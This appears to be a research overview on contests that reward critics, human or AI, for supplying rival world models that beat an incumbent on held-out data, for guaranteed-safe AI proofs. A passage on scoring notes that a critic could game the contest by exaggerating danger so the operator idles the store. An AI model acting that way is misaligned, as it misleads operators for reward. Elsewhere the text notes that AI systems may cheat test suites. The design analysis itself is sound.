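# Rewarding critics who supply a better-performing rival world model

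## Why a critic might be asked for a whole model

A world model is a mathematical description or computer program that gives the probabilities of what happens next, given the present situation and the actions taken. Epidemiologists use world models to forecast outbreaks, and engineers use them to check aircraft controllers. AI systems can now write world models too, but such a program may run without errors and still describe the world badly. One way to find the mistakes is to reward critics, human or AI, for pointing them out. Under a stricter version of this idea, the critic must supply a complete alternative model, the rival, and is rewarded only if the rival predicts new observations better than the model already in use, the incumbent.

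### A proof about a model

The quality of a world model matters most when a safety proof depends on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that would give an AI system a proof about the harm it might do, or at least a numerical bound on that harm. The methods need three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states formally, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification.

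In the formal definition, the policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a probability distribution over the next state and observation, or a set of distributions where the modellers are unsure. The specification ψ takes a policy and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Because the actual world is not an argument of ψ, everything the verifier establishes concerns the policy's behaviour inside m. Proofs in pure mathematics have the same limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, a rigorous proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are.

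Suppose an AI controller decides when to charge and discharge a store of grid batteries, and the specification allows at most a 0.03 chance of overheating in any hour. The incumbent world model, A, gives a 0.02 chance in every hour that the controller runs, so the verifier certifies the controller. Now suppose the true model is B, which includes the outside temperature. Under B, the chance of overheating is 0.01 in cool hours, which make up 80% of the total, and 0.06 in hot hours, which make up the other 20%. The certified controller therefore runs at twice the permitted risk in hot hours, even though the verifier's proof is correct about A.

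Dalrymple and colleagues know about this gap and offer several ways to narrow it. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A cautious version of A might give the chance only as a range from 0.01 to 0.06, and the verifier would then refuse the certificate. But the modellers would have to know how wide to make the range, and the wide range would also ground the controller on cool days, when it is safe.

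They also show how to account for doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.98 over a day and about 0.49 over thirty days. Estimating ε is a harder problem than this decay, because a team that never thought about the weather cannot work out ε from A.

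Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. The reply seems right, but it only helps if somebody does inspect the assumptions and can tell a bad one from a harmless one.

### Where the trust now sits

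This inspection work is growing. Since mid-2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI to build tools for this kind of mathematical assurance. It originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use the tools, but it dropped that plan and moved the £18 million into a broader toolkit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the needed skills anyway.

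In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes fleets of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) producing formal models, specifications and proofs, while software checks the proofs. As this grows, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit. The volume is already awkward for human readers. Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The same job would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

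The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and energy, transport and medical devices will follow as the tools mature. A battery store therefore belongs to the later and harder part of the plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* places the programme within a wider research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

Better proof checkers will not find the missing temperature. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that a small trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases and tests sample only some. That is an advantage for software, but for a controller in the physical world, "all cases" means all the cases in the world model, and A contains no hot hours. Ammann's list of what auditing tools should reveal includes edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Hidden assumptions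 are the hardest of these to demonstrate.

### Errors that no single observation exposes

Some errors are easy to prove. Suppose a model gives zero probability to overheating when the air is below 5 °C, and then a battery overheats at 2 °C. The critic can refute the model with that one log entry, without a theory of batteries, an alternative model or a statistical argument.

Model A has no such weak point. It gives every hour a 0.02 chance of overheating, so an overheated battery on a hot day is an unlikely event that A allows for. B makes it unlikely too. Nor does the total help, because A happens to be right on average: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.02. The expected numbers of overheating events over 1,000 hours look like this:

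| Hours | Number of hours | Expected under A | Expected under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 800 | 16 | 8 |
| Hot | 200 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The difference appears only when the record is split by temperature, which A does not include. This also limits another safeguard that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if observations stop fitting the world model. A monitor that compared the number of overheating events with A's forecast would detect no problem. A better monitor might detect that the events cluster in the afternoons, but this would not show whether the cause was heat, heavy demand or the maintenance schedule, and each needs a different repair.

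Temperature is an omitted variable in A, meaning that it affects the outcome but is missing from the model. The broader fault is a wrong abstraction. An abstraction is the choice of which distinctions in the world a model keeps and which it merges, and this choice can be wrong even when the model includes the right quantities. For example, a model that tracks only the store's average temperature merges a safe state, in which every rack is warm, with a dangerous one, in which a single rack is very hot and the others are cool. Modelers often merge states deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and verification more tractable, with some loss of accuracy.

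Every usable model leaves things out, so pointing out an omission is a weak criticism on its own. Model A, for example, ignores humidity, wind, the age of the cells and the day of the week. A critic paid per complaint could produce hundreds like these in an afternoon. Most would be correct, but nearly all would be useless to the people who maintain A, who need to know which omissions change its predictions and by how much.

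### The contest

Asking for a rival model is a way to find out. The contest has five steps.

1. The critic makes a complaint about the incumbent, for instance that A ignores outside temperature.
2. The critic turns the complaint into a rival, a complete model that gives a probability for everything the incumbent gives one for. An AI critic may write this program itself. In the example the rival is B.
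3. A judge scores both models on held-out data, which are observations that nobody used to build or tune either model.
4. The critic receives a payment that depends on how much better the rival did.
5. The people responsible for the incumbent decide whether to replace it, repair it or restrict its use, and the verifier runs again on whatever model they adopt. With B in place, the controller fails the specification in hot hours and passes in cool ones.

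The idea of asking a critic for a whole model comes from Imre Lakatos's view of how science discards theories. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, held that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". The better theory must account for the old one's successes and also predict new facts, some of which are then confirmed by observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that he meant scientists should always keep a failing theory until a better one arrives. The operator of a battery store certainly need not wait for a rival model, since they can switch the controller off without one.

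A rival model gives the operator something to act on. A complaint about temperature is only a reason to worry, while B shows that the trouble is confined to a fifth of the hours, and the verifier can use B directly. Requiring a model also makes an empty complaint more work, because a critic who blames the day of the week has to build the weekday model and watch it lose.

A contest that accepted only complete models would lose the knowledge of critics who are right but cannot build one. A technician may know from long experience that the store has problems in summer but have no idea how to write a probabilistic program. It is probably sensible to keep an easier route open for single refuting observations and informal warnings, which someone else can turn into a model, and to reserve the contest for claims that only a comparison of models can settle.

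How well this works in practice is unknown. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no trial of the full contest on AI-written world models. The nearest work it found, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), rewards an exploring AI agent for improving a single world model's predictions. At each step, the reward is the model's prediction error minus the error expected to remain after the model learns from the new observation. A second neural network, which the paper calls the critic, estimates that remaining error. The reward tracks improvement in prediction, but the critic doesn't allege a flaw in the model or propose a replacement.

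### Scoring predictions on new observations

The third step relies on a few ideas from statistics, the simplest of which is held-out data. Suppose the battery store has a log of 1,000 hours. The builders of A and B may study the first 700 hours freely, but the judge hides the last 300 from them. Those 300 hours are the held-out data, and only they count towards the result.

To compare the models on those hours, the judge gives each prediction a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and with natural logarithms the scores are measured in nats. If a battery overheats in a hot hour, A gave this a probability of 0.02 and scores ln 0.02 = −3.91, while B gave it 0.06 and scores ln 0.06 = −2.81, so B gains 1.10 nats on A. If nothing happens, A scores ln 0.98 = −0.020 and B scores ln 0.94 = −0.062, so A gains 0.042 nats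 on B. Although B is the true model, it scores slightly lower than A in 94% of hot hours and much higher in the other 6%. A single hour therefore can't show which model is better, so the judge adds up the scores over many. The exception is an hour in which something happens that a model gave zero probability. That model scores minus infinity, which no later scores can offset.

Hiding some of the data guards against overfitting. A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the data used to build it, so that it scores better on those data than on new data. Suppose the first 700 hours contain 14 overheating events, and 5 of them happen to occur in the 100 hours that fell on Tuesdays. A critic proposes a model that gives overheating a chance of 0.05 in each Tuesday hour and 0.015 in every other hour. On those 700 hours, this model beats A by about 2.0 nats. If Tuesdays are no different from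 other days, we should expect it to score about 1.7 nats worse than A over the next 700 hours.

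## How an AI critic turns a complaint into a runnable rival

Model B and the Tuesday model both start from a complaint that A leaves something out, and the log gives each complaint some support. A critic that built a full rival for every such complaint would waste most of its effort, so it needs a quick way to sort them first. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical test to sort an AI critic's complaints. A second AI system then rewrites the model to address those that pass.

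### From a complaint to a program

CriticAL gives a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo) the incumbent's source code and a description of the dataset and its columns, but not the observations. From the code and column names, the model guesses where the incumbent may go wrong. It writes each guess as a short Python function that reduces a whole dataset to one number, called a test statistic. For the battery store, such a function might count the overheating events in hot hours.

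CriticAL then checks what the incumbent predicts for that number. Because the incumbent is a probabilistic model, it can generate artificial datasets, and CriticAL runs the function on many of these and on the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the number is at least as large as in the real one. Suppose 140 of the 700 hours open to the builders were hot, and 8 of the 14 overheating events happened in those hours. Logs simulated from A contain 2.8 overheating events in hot hours on average, and about 0.7% of them contain 8 or more, so the p-value is 0.007. The p-value for the 5 events on Tuesdays is 0.05.

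A critic that makes enough guesses will get a small p-value by luck. CriticAL therefore multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics it tried (a Bonferroni correction). If it tried five, the temperature complaint ends up at 0.04 and the Tuesday complaint at 0.25, so a threshold of 0.05 keeps only the first. But extra guesses can make even a correct complaint fail. If CriticAL tried 24 statistics, the number Li and colleagues used in their larger experiments, the temperature complaint ends up at 0.18 and is dropped too.

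A language model then explains each surviving discrepancy in words. The revising model receives the old program, the test function and the explanation, and writes a new program, the rival. Here it would replace A's single chance of overheating with two, one for hot hours and one for cool hours. Standard software finds parameter values that fit the data. The simplest method uses the observed frequencies, 8 in 140 (0.057) and 6 in 560 (0.011), which are close to the true values in B, 0.06 and 0.01. The last step is to score the rival, which now gives a probability for every hour.

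This assumes the log has a temperature column. CriticAL's functions can only use what is in the dataset, so if the store hadn't recorded the temperature, the critic would have to find a weather record first.

### A variable left out on purpose

Li and colleagues first tried CriticAL on a model from which they had deliberately left out a variable. They generated artificial measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The radon level depended on the floor (basement or first floor) and the uranium in the area, plus random noise. The incumbent model used only uranium. They also added data columns for county and soil, which sounded relevant but had no effect.

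A complaint can be true and statistically significant and still lead to a poor rival. CriticAL produced twenty critiques, five of them significant at a threshold of 0.01. Four of the five cited the floor. The fifth correctly noted that the incumbent got the range of radon values wrong, but without giving a reason, and the revising model responded by adding variables indiscriminately.

For comparison, a naive critic saw the data and the incumbent's predictions but ran no tests. It mostly recommended making the model bigger. The revisions that followed often added every available variable, including county and soil.

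In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured false alarms. They paired some datasets with the model that had produced them and others with a deliberately flawed model, such as a normal distribution for data with many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At any given false alarm rate, CriticAL found more of the real faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance did, because it chose statistics to suit the model, such as a measure of extreme values for the normal distribution.

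On real datasets, CriticAL often split the data by one of the inputs, for instance to compare the spread of radon readings in basements and on first floors. Splitting the battery log by temperature is the same kind of check.

### Revising models that experts wrote

The harder test used real data and models by human experts. Li and colleagues took 36 pairs of a model and a dataset from a public database maintained by users of Stan, a programming language for statistical models. The pairs covered subjects such as earnings, children's test scores and radon. For each pair, CriticAL kept up to five of its most significant statistics, with a loose threshold of 0.15 after the correction. The revising model made three attempts at each.

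They scored the results with leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each observation if it were fitted to all the others. The best revision beat the expert's original by more than two standard errors (a standard error measures how much a difference would vary by chance) on 82% of datasets, and the original won by that margin on 6%. These percentages would fit 14 clear wins and 1 clear loss on 17 datasets. If so, many of the 36 pairs presumably produced no complaint that passed the filter.

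They then compared CriticAL with a data-blind critic, which read only the incumbent's program. CriticAL's revisions won by more than two standard errors on 53% of datasets, and the data-blind critic's won on 29%. Testing complaints against data evidently helps, but a program's assumptions are visible in its code, and a critic that only reads the code can sometimes do better.

A weakness of the 82% figure is that Li and colleagues compared the best of up to fifteen revisions with one original on each dataset. They also scored the revisions on the observations the critic had used to make them. Leave-one-out scoring leaves out one observation at a time when the software fits the parameters, but the critic has already used all of the observations to decide what to add.

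The Tuesday model shows how this can mislead. Suppose the judge leaves out one of the 700 hours at a time and refits both the Tuesday model and a version of A with a single adjustable chance of overheating. The Tuesday model still wins by about 0.9 nats, even though Tuesdays are no different from other days. This kind of selection seems unlikely to explain clear wins on four datasets in five, but it probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

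Some correct complaints also failed because of programming mistakes. In one case, the revising model chose the right kind of probability distribution but put its inputs in the wrong order. A contest that rewards only performance would give the critic nothing for that complaint.

### When background knowledge gets in the way

The system that revised the models came from an earlier paper, *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), which automated the statistician George Box's cycle of building, fitting and criticising models. In each round, a language model proposes several programs, and software fits and scores them. A second language model looks at the best programs, their scores and a summary of their predictions, and writes advice for the next round. Unlike CriticAL, this critic doesn't have to show that a complaint is statistically significant.

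They compared the resulting programs with expert ones on four real datasets and eight variants. The real data might have been in a language model's training set, so the variants used newly simulated observations, and four of them also removed every label that revealed the subject. The AI-written programs matched the expert ones on 9 of the 12 datasets, again by leave-one-out score.

Two of the three losses came from counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. When the data were labeled as animal populations, the language model wrote a standard model of population growth, which cannot represent the decline at the start of the record. On the real data it scored 31 nats worse than the expert's program. On simulated data without labels, it fitted a flexible curve and came within 6 nats of the expert's program. This is worrying for a contest about wrong abstractions, because an AI critic may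 make the same textbook assumptions as whoever wrote the incumbent.

Li, Fox and Goodman also tested whether the system could repair a wrong model well enough to predict beyond the data it was given. They simulated predators and prey with a slightly altered version of the standard equations, then gave the system the standard version and part of the simulated data. Its repaired equations predicted the rest of the data better than the standard ones. One of these better-performing rivals still got the mechanism wrong, because it included a ceiling on the number of prey and a limit on how fast predators can eat, neither of which was in the equations that generated the data.

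### Beating expert forecasters

The contest requires a test on held-out data. The largest attempt of this kind is Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. In ERA, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score on a task. ERA keeps every version and chooses which to rewrite next by balancing versions that score well against versions it has rarely tried.

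In one task, ERA wrote programs to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. It competed against a strong incumbent, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. For each forecasting period in the 2024/25 season, ERA searched through about 2,000 versions of its program and selected one by its performance over the preceding six weeks. ERA had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble. The score penalises forecast ranges for being too wide and for missing the outcome.

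In a separate test over three weeks, 14 AI-written strategies beat the ensemble. Ten of them were hybrids of two existing methods, so a rival can win without containing a new idea.

But the test was unfair to the experts. Hospitals send in some reports late and correct others, so each week's figures keep changing. The expert teams forecast from provisional figures, while ERA used the records as they stood on 1 May 2025, after most of the corrections. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged ignoring this difference.

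Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed. ERA and the ensemble performed equally well when the figure changed by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower than the ensemble's when it changed by more than 25%. They attribute nearly all of the gain to the corrected data.

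ERA's later record is better. Bracher and Funk report that a revised version submitted live forecasts during the 2025/26 season and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. Live forecasts cannot use later corrections, so this is much stronger evidence that AI-written models can beat expert ones on unseen data. The result covers only one season, though, and Bracher and Funk caution that relative performance can change markedly over time.

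The same leak could easily occur at the battery store. If technicians correct faulty sensor readings a week later, a rival that uses the corrected log will seem to predict better than an incumbent that had to use the raw one. The judge has to give both models only the information available at the time of each prediction.

### Rivals in simulated worlds

In a simulator, nobody corrects the data afterwards, and the experimenters know the true model. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built *BoxingGym*, a set of ten simulated environments based on scientific models, including models of animal growth, the spread of a disease and predator–prey populations. An AI agent chooses up to ten experiments, sees the outcomes and then predicts new ones. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o on its own with Box's Apprentice, a version that also writes and fits a statistical program.

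Writing the program didn't reliably improve the predictions. With so few observations, Box's Apprentice tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. These language models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. But small samples are a problem for any critic that must build a rival from a handful of rare accidents.

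Gandhi and colleagues also asked the agents to explain their findings to a second AI agent that had run no experiments. This novice made worse predictions than the agent that had run them. The explanation evidently left out some of the knowledge, which is a reason to ask a critic for a program as well as a description.

A simulator also allows less noisy scoring. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tests a newer system against Box's Apprentice on seven of the ten environments and measures most errors against the true average outcome. The operator of a battery store sees only individual, noisy outcomes.

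The AI-written programs closest to a full world model are models of video games. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modelled two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. A language model writes many small programs, each covering one rule, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. If program *i* gives the next observation *o* a probability pᵢ(*o*), the combined model gives it a probability proportional to the product of all the pᵢ(*o*)^θᵢ. The system fits the weights θᵢ to the observed frames and deletes programs with very low weights.

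An ordinary program predicts a single outcome and rules out all the others, so one mistake would ruin its log score. PoE-World avoids this by adding noise to each program's prediction.

PoE-World was tested against WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game. On 1,000 random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World exactly predicted the next observation 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines. PoE-World also did better on a rearranged level that was not in its demonstration.

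Two results from this work show how much depends on the choice of test data. All the methods scored about the same on random frames from Pong, because a player making random moves rarely hits the ball, so the frames show little of the game's physics. In Montezuma's Revenge, Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed a set of rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Prediction accuracy fell only from 31% to 30%, but an agent that planned with the model succeeded in 2 of 9 attempts, down from 5 of 9. A judge who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference, though nine attempts are too few to be sure of its size.

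### Which parts of the contest these systems have tried

The experiments cover the first three steps of the contest unevenly:

| System | Complaint about the incumbent | Incumbent or comparison | Data for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticAL | Yes, with a significance test | Expert models in Stan | The data that guided the revision |
| Li, Fox and Goodman | Written advice between rounds | Expert models; standard predator–prey equations | The data used for building; later parts of a simulated record |
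| ERA | None required | CDC ensemble | Later weeks, with corrected records |
| Box's Apprentice | None required | GPT-4o without a statistical program | New outcomes from a simulator |
| PoE-World | None required | WorldCoder's AI-written program | Random frames and altered levels |

CriticAL produces the most convincing complaints, but its test of the resulting rival is among the weakest. ERA's live successor had the best test, but its programs only had to forecast well, not identify a fault in the CDC ensemble. Combining CriticAL's kind of complaint with that kind of test looks feasible with current AI systems, since each already works to some degree.

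None of these systems was rewarded as a critic. ERA's search rewards programs for higher performance scores, not for justified complaints. The closest thing to a reward for criticism is a line in one of CriticAL's prompts that promises the language model a million dollars for a good summary of the discrepancy. The experiments also didn't run a verifier on the winning model.

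## Making models with different variables comparable

Once the critic has a runnable rival, the judge has to compare two programs with different variables. A's state records only whether a battery has overheated, while B's also records whether the hour is hot or cool. If the judge scored each model on its whole state, B would have to predict the weather too. If its only information about the weather is that 20% of hours are hot, B would lose 0.50 nats an hour on average, or about 150 nats over 300 held-out hours. Its better forecasts of overheating should gain it only 2.4 nats over the same period.

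The judge should instead score both models on an outcome that the log records and both models predict, in this case whether a battery overheated in each hour. Each model can keep its own internal variables, as long as it has a rule for turning its internal state into a probability of that outcome. B predicts better than A only when it is given the temperature. Without it, B averages over hot and cool hours and gives a probability of 0.02, the same as A.

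### Rules of entry

A fair comparison needs five rules:

- Both models predict the same recorded outcomes at the same resolution.
- Both may read the same inputs, and only those that the operator had at the time of the prediction.
- Both take the same actions as given.
- Each gives some probability to every outcome that the log could contain.
- The critic and the incumbent's builders freeze their programs before anyone opens the held-out data.

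Resolution matters because vague predictions are easier to get right. Suppose the log records the temperature of the hottest rack to the nearest degree, and the next reading is 34 °C. A fine-grained model gave 34 °C a probability of 0.15 and the whole range from 30 to 39 °C a probability of 0.90. A coarse model predicts only ten-degree ranges and gave this one 0.70. If the judge scores each model on its own scale, the coarse one wins by 1.54 nats. If the judge scores both on the ten-degree range, the fine-grained one wins by 0.25. It also wins, by 0.76, if the coarse model spreads its 0.70 evenly over the ten values. (Which resolution a model ought to use is a separate question, which code length can help to settle.)

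*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that the log score for a continuous quantity uses the forecast's probability density, if it has one. Densities depend on units. The same temperature forecast has a density 1.8 times lower per degree Fahrenheit than per degree Celsius, so a judge who scored two models in different units could give the Celsius model an unearned 0.59 nats per reading, or 176 nats over 300 hourly readings. A simulator that outputs one exact temperature has no density. The paper also notes that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the scoring rule, so the judge should fix the rule in advance.

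The rule about inputs excludes information that arrives after the start of the hour being predicted. Suppose a sensor in the battery cabinet logs the temperature at the end of each hour, after any overheating has pushed it up. A rival that uses this reading might give overheating a probability of 0.95 in the hours when it happened and 0.001 in the others. With 6 events in 300 hours, it would beat A by 29 nats, about twelve times B's expected lead, but it would be useless to a controller that has to act at the start of the hour. B's temperature input needs checking for the same reason. It should be the temperature at the start of the hour, or a forecast made before then, and not the hour's average.

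### Actions and impossible events

The judge gives both models the controller's actions and scores only their predictions of the outcome. The recorded actions can still reveal that outcome. If an emergency cut-out stops the charging when a battery gets too hot, and the log lists the stop as the controller's action, that action shows that the battery overheated. The judge should instead give the models the command that the controller issued at the start of the hour.

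The critic must not influence the actions either. If its rival model advised the operator during the test, the critic could gain by exaggerating the danger of charging. The operator would leave the store idle, which is easier to predict, and the exaggerated forecast would never be tested. Charging in a hot hour carries a 0.06 chance of overheating, so even a forecast of exactly 0.06 scores −0.227 nats on average. If an idle store has a 0.001 chance of overheating, an inaccurate forecast of 0.005 still averages −0.010 nats.

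*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. A scoring rule can fail to reward correct forecasts if a wrong forecast for an action with predictable results outscores the right forecast for an action with less predictable results. Scoring forecasts against a log recorded before the contest avoids this problem, but it cannot test forecasts about actions the controller never took.

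Requiring every outcome to have some probability keeps a good rival from being ruined by a single zero. Suppose a rival leads A by 3 nats after 299 hours but gives zero probability to overheating in an idle store. If an idle battery overheats in the last hour, the rival's total score falls to minus infinity. The critic can prevent this by submitting a mixture of 99.9% the rival's forecast and 0.1% A's. The mixture scores at most 0.001 nats an hour below the rival, and it cannot fall behind A by more than 6.9 nats in any one hour. The verifier has to receive the mixture too. Otherwise it could use the rival's zero to prove that an idle store is safe, while the judge scored a program that gives overheating some probability.

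Zeros can also arise by accident. Many simulators generate possible outcomes without calculating their probabilities, so the program has to run many simulations and count how often each outcome occurs. With 100 runs per hour, an event whose true chance is 0.01 fails to appear in 37% of hours and gets an estimated probability of zero.

Freezing a program means fixing its code, parameters and random seed, along with any AI model or online service it calls. Otherwise, a program with web access could look up the incident reports. A frozen program may still learn from each held-out hour after the judge scores that hour, provided the learning rule is part of the frozen code and the incumbent is allowed to do the same.

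### When nobody recorded the variable

If the log has no temperature column, B can't use the temperature, but a rival model can treat the weather as a hidden state, which it infers from other observations. Its initial probability that the hour is hot is 20%. If a battery overheats, that probability rises to 0.2 × 0.06 / 0.02 = 60%. Suppose that 90% of hot hours and 2.5% of cool hours are followed by a hot hour. The next hour is then hot with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%. The rival's predicted chance of overheating in that hour is 0.0375, nearly twice A's figure.

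This helps only a little, because overheating is rare and so the rival usually has little evidence about the weather. With these figures, the rival should gain less than a tenth of what B gains from a thermometer. Other columns, such as the time of day or the power that the cooling fans draw, could help a lot more. The name of the hidden state doesn't affect the score, so the same program would do equally well if the critic called the state "heavy demand".

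The alternative is to gather new data. A nearby weather station may have hourly records, which the judge can add to the old log if the operator could have had each reading in time. Otherwise, someone has to install a thermometer and wait for new readings. A small win by a hidden-state rival might justify buying the thermometer.

### Models that list only what is possible

So far each model has given every outcome a single probability, but world models for safety proofs may deliberately leave some probabilities out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterministic models for things that are too complex to predict, such as people. A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for all of them. For the battery store, such a model might include the possibility that a technician leaves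 a cabinet door open in any hour.

Their preference for caution leads to over-approximation, where a model may include some things that can't happen so that it doesn't miss any that can. The technical idea behind this is sound abstraction. An abstraction links each state of a detailed model to the states of a coarser model that describe it. It is sound if the coarse model allows for everything the detailed model can do next.

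Suppose the detailed model tracks the temperature of every rack, and the coarse one tracks only whether the hottest rack is below 40 °C, between 40 and 60 °C, or above 60 °C. A rack at 39 °C can pass 40 °C within an hour, so the coarse model must allow a move from the lowest band to the middle one. It then also allows this move when the hottest rack is at 10 °C, even though it can't happen. These extra moves may cause false alarms, but if the coarse model never reaches the top band, the detailed one doesn't either. A model that tracks only the average temperature is unsound if it rules out trouble when the average is 30 °C, because a single rack could still be hot.

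A sound abstraction is only as good as the detailed model beneath it. If the detailed model leaves out the weather, its sound abstractions can too. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss starting from the laws of physics, which would remove much of this worry. But they expect this to require immense computation, and facts about the actual batteries would still have to come from data.

### What the judge can check instead

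A model that gives a set of probabilities has no single log score. For example, the cautious version of A puts the chance of overheating between 0.01 and 0.06. Over 300 hours, 6 of them with overheating, it scores −19.8 nats if the judge picks the most favourable value for each hour and −45.8 if the judge picks the least favourable. The original A scores −29.4, so the cautious version scores 9.6 nats higher or 16.4 lower, depending on the judge's choice.

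The judge can still check whether the set contains what happened. If a model lists the possible outcomes, one outcome outside the list refutes it. Testing a range of probabilities takes a longer record. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a test in which the number of events must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For cautious A over 300 hours, these sums are 3 and 18, so a count of 6 events passes. For the 60 hot hours, the sums are 0.6 and 3.6, so 4 events would fail even though the true chance, 0.06, is inside the range. The judge would have to allow a margin for luck in groups this small.

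A model that allows every probability from 0 to 1 always passes this test, so the judge also has to measure how wide the model's range is. For a predicted range of values, the interval score combines both checks by adding the width of the range to 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better, and a smaller α penalizes misses more. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the group behind the US COVID-19 ensemble used an average of such scores to choose its component models.

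Suppose α is 0.1, one model predicts rack temperatures of 30 to 40 °C, and another predicts 20 to 55 °C. If one reading in twenty misses the narrow range by 2 °C, the narrow range still scores better, averaging 12 against 35 for the wide one. With this α, the score favours ranges that miss about 10% of outcomes. That may suit hospital planning, but a bound in a safety proof is supposed to cover rare outcomes too.

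### Scoring sets of probabilities

The log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect a higher score from reporting the probability they believe than from any other report. Ideally, the judge would have a strictly proper score for sets of probabilities too. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper, as Konek recounts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give a version of the result in which even a score that is proper, but not strictly proper, must be the same for every forecast.

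Comparing two forecasters shows why. "Proper" here means that an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. The first forecaster has no idea whether the battery will overheat and accepts every probability from 0 to 1. That range includes certainty that it will and certainty that it won't, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "0.06" whatever happens. The second forecaster believes the probability is exactly 0.06, so "0.06" must score at least as well on average as "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always get the same score.

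So at least one requirement has to be dropped. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop strictness, so an honest report is still among the best, but others can tie with it. They say the philosopher Jim Joyce would instead drop the requirement that accuracy be a single number. In a contest, their approach would let some critics misreport without penalty, while Joyce's would leave some contests without a winner.

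Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a set of probabilities by the decision it leads to. The operator chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set, and the score is the loss that action then incurs. Suppose overheating is a loss of 100 and an hour with the store switched off is a loss of 3. Running the store then has the smaller expected loss only if the chance of overheating is below 0.03, which is the limit in the specification.

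| World model | Operator's decision | Average cost per hour | Average cost per hot hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.02) | Always run | 2.0 | 6 |
| Cautious A (0.01 to 0.06) | Always switch off | 3.0 | 3 |
| B (0.01 if cool, 0.06 if hot) | Switch off in hot hours | 1.4 | 3 |

The cautious model comes last on average cost. Fröhlich and Williamson instead score forecasts by the worst case, which here is the hot hours, and on that score the cautious model ties with B and beats A. Worst-case scoring suits a specification that has to hold in every hour. They prove that no forecast scores better than the true set, although others may tie with it. For example, a flat forecast of 0.06 also keeps the store switched off and scores the same as the cautious range. They also show that the best-scoring forecast can underestimate future losses, so the judge still needs to compare the forecast with the record.

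Singh and colleagues break such ties with a lottery. The operator announces several ways of weighting the probabilities in a set, picks one at random after seeing the report, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. Honest reporting is then the forecaster's only best strategy, provided the operator's decision responds to small differences in probability. A choice of charging rate might meet this condition, but a simple on–off switch does not, because it treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 alike.

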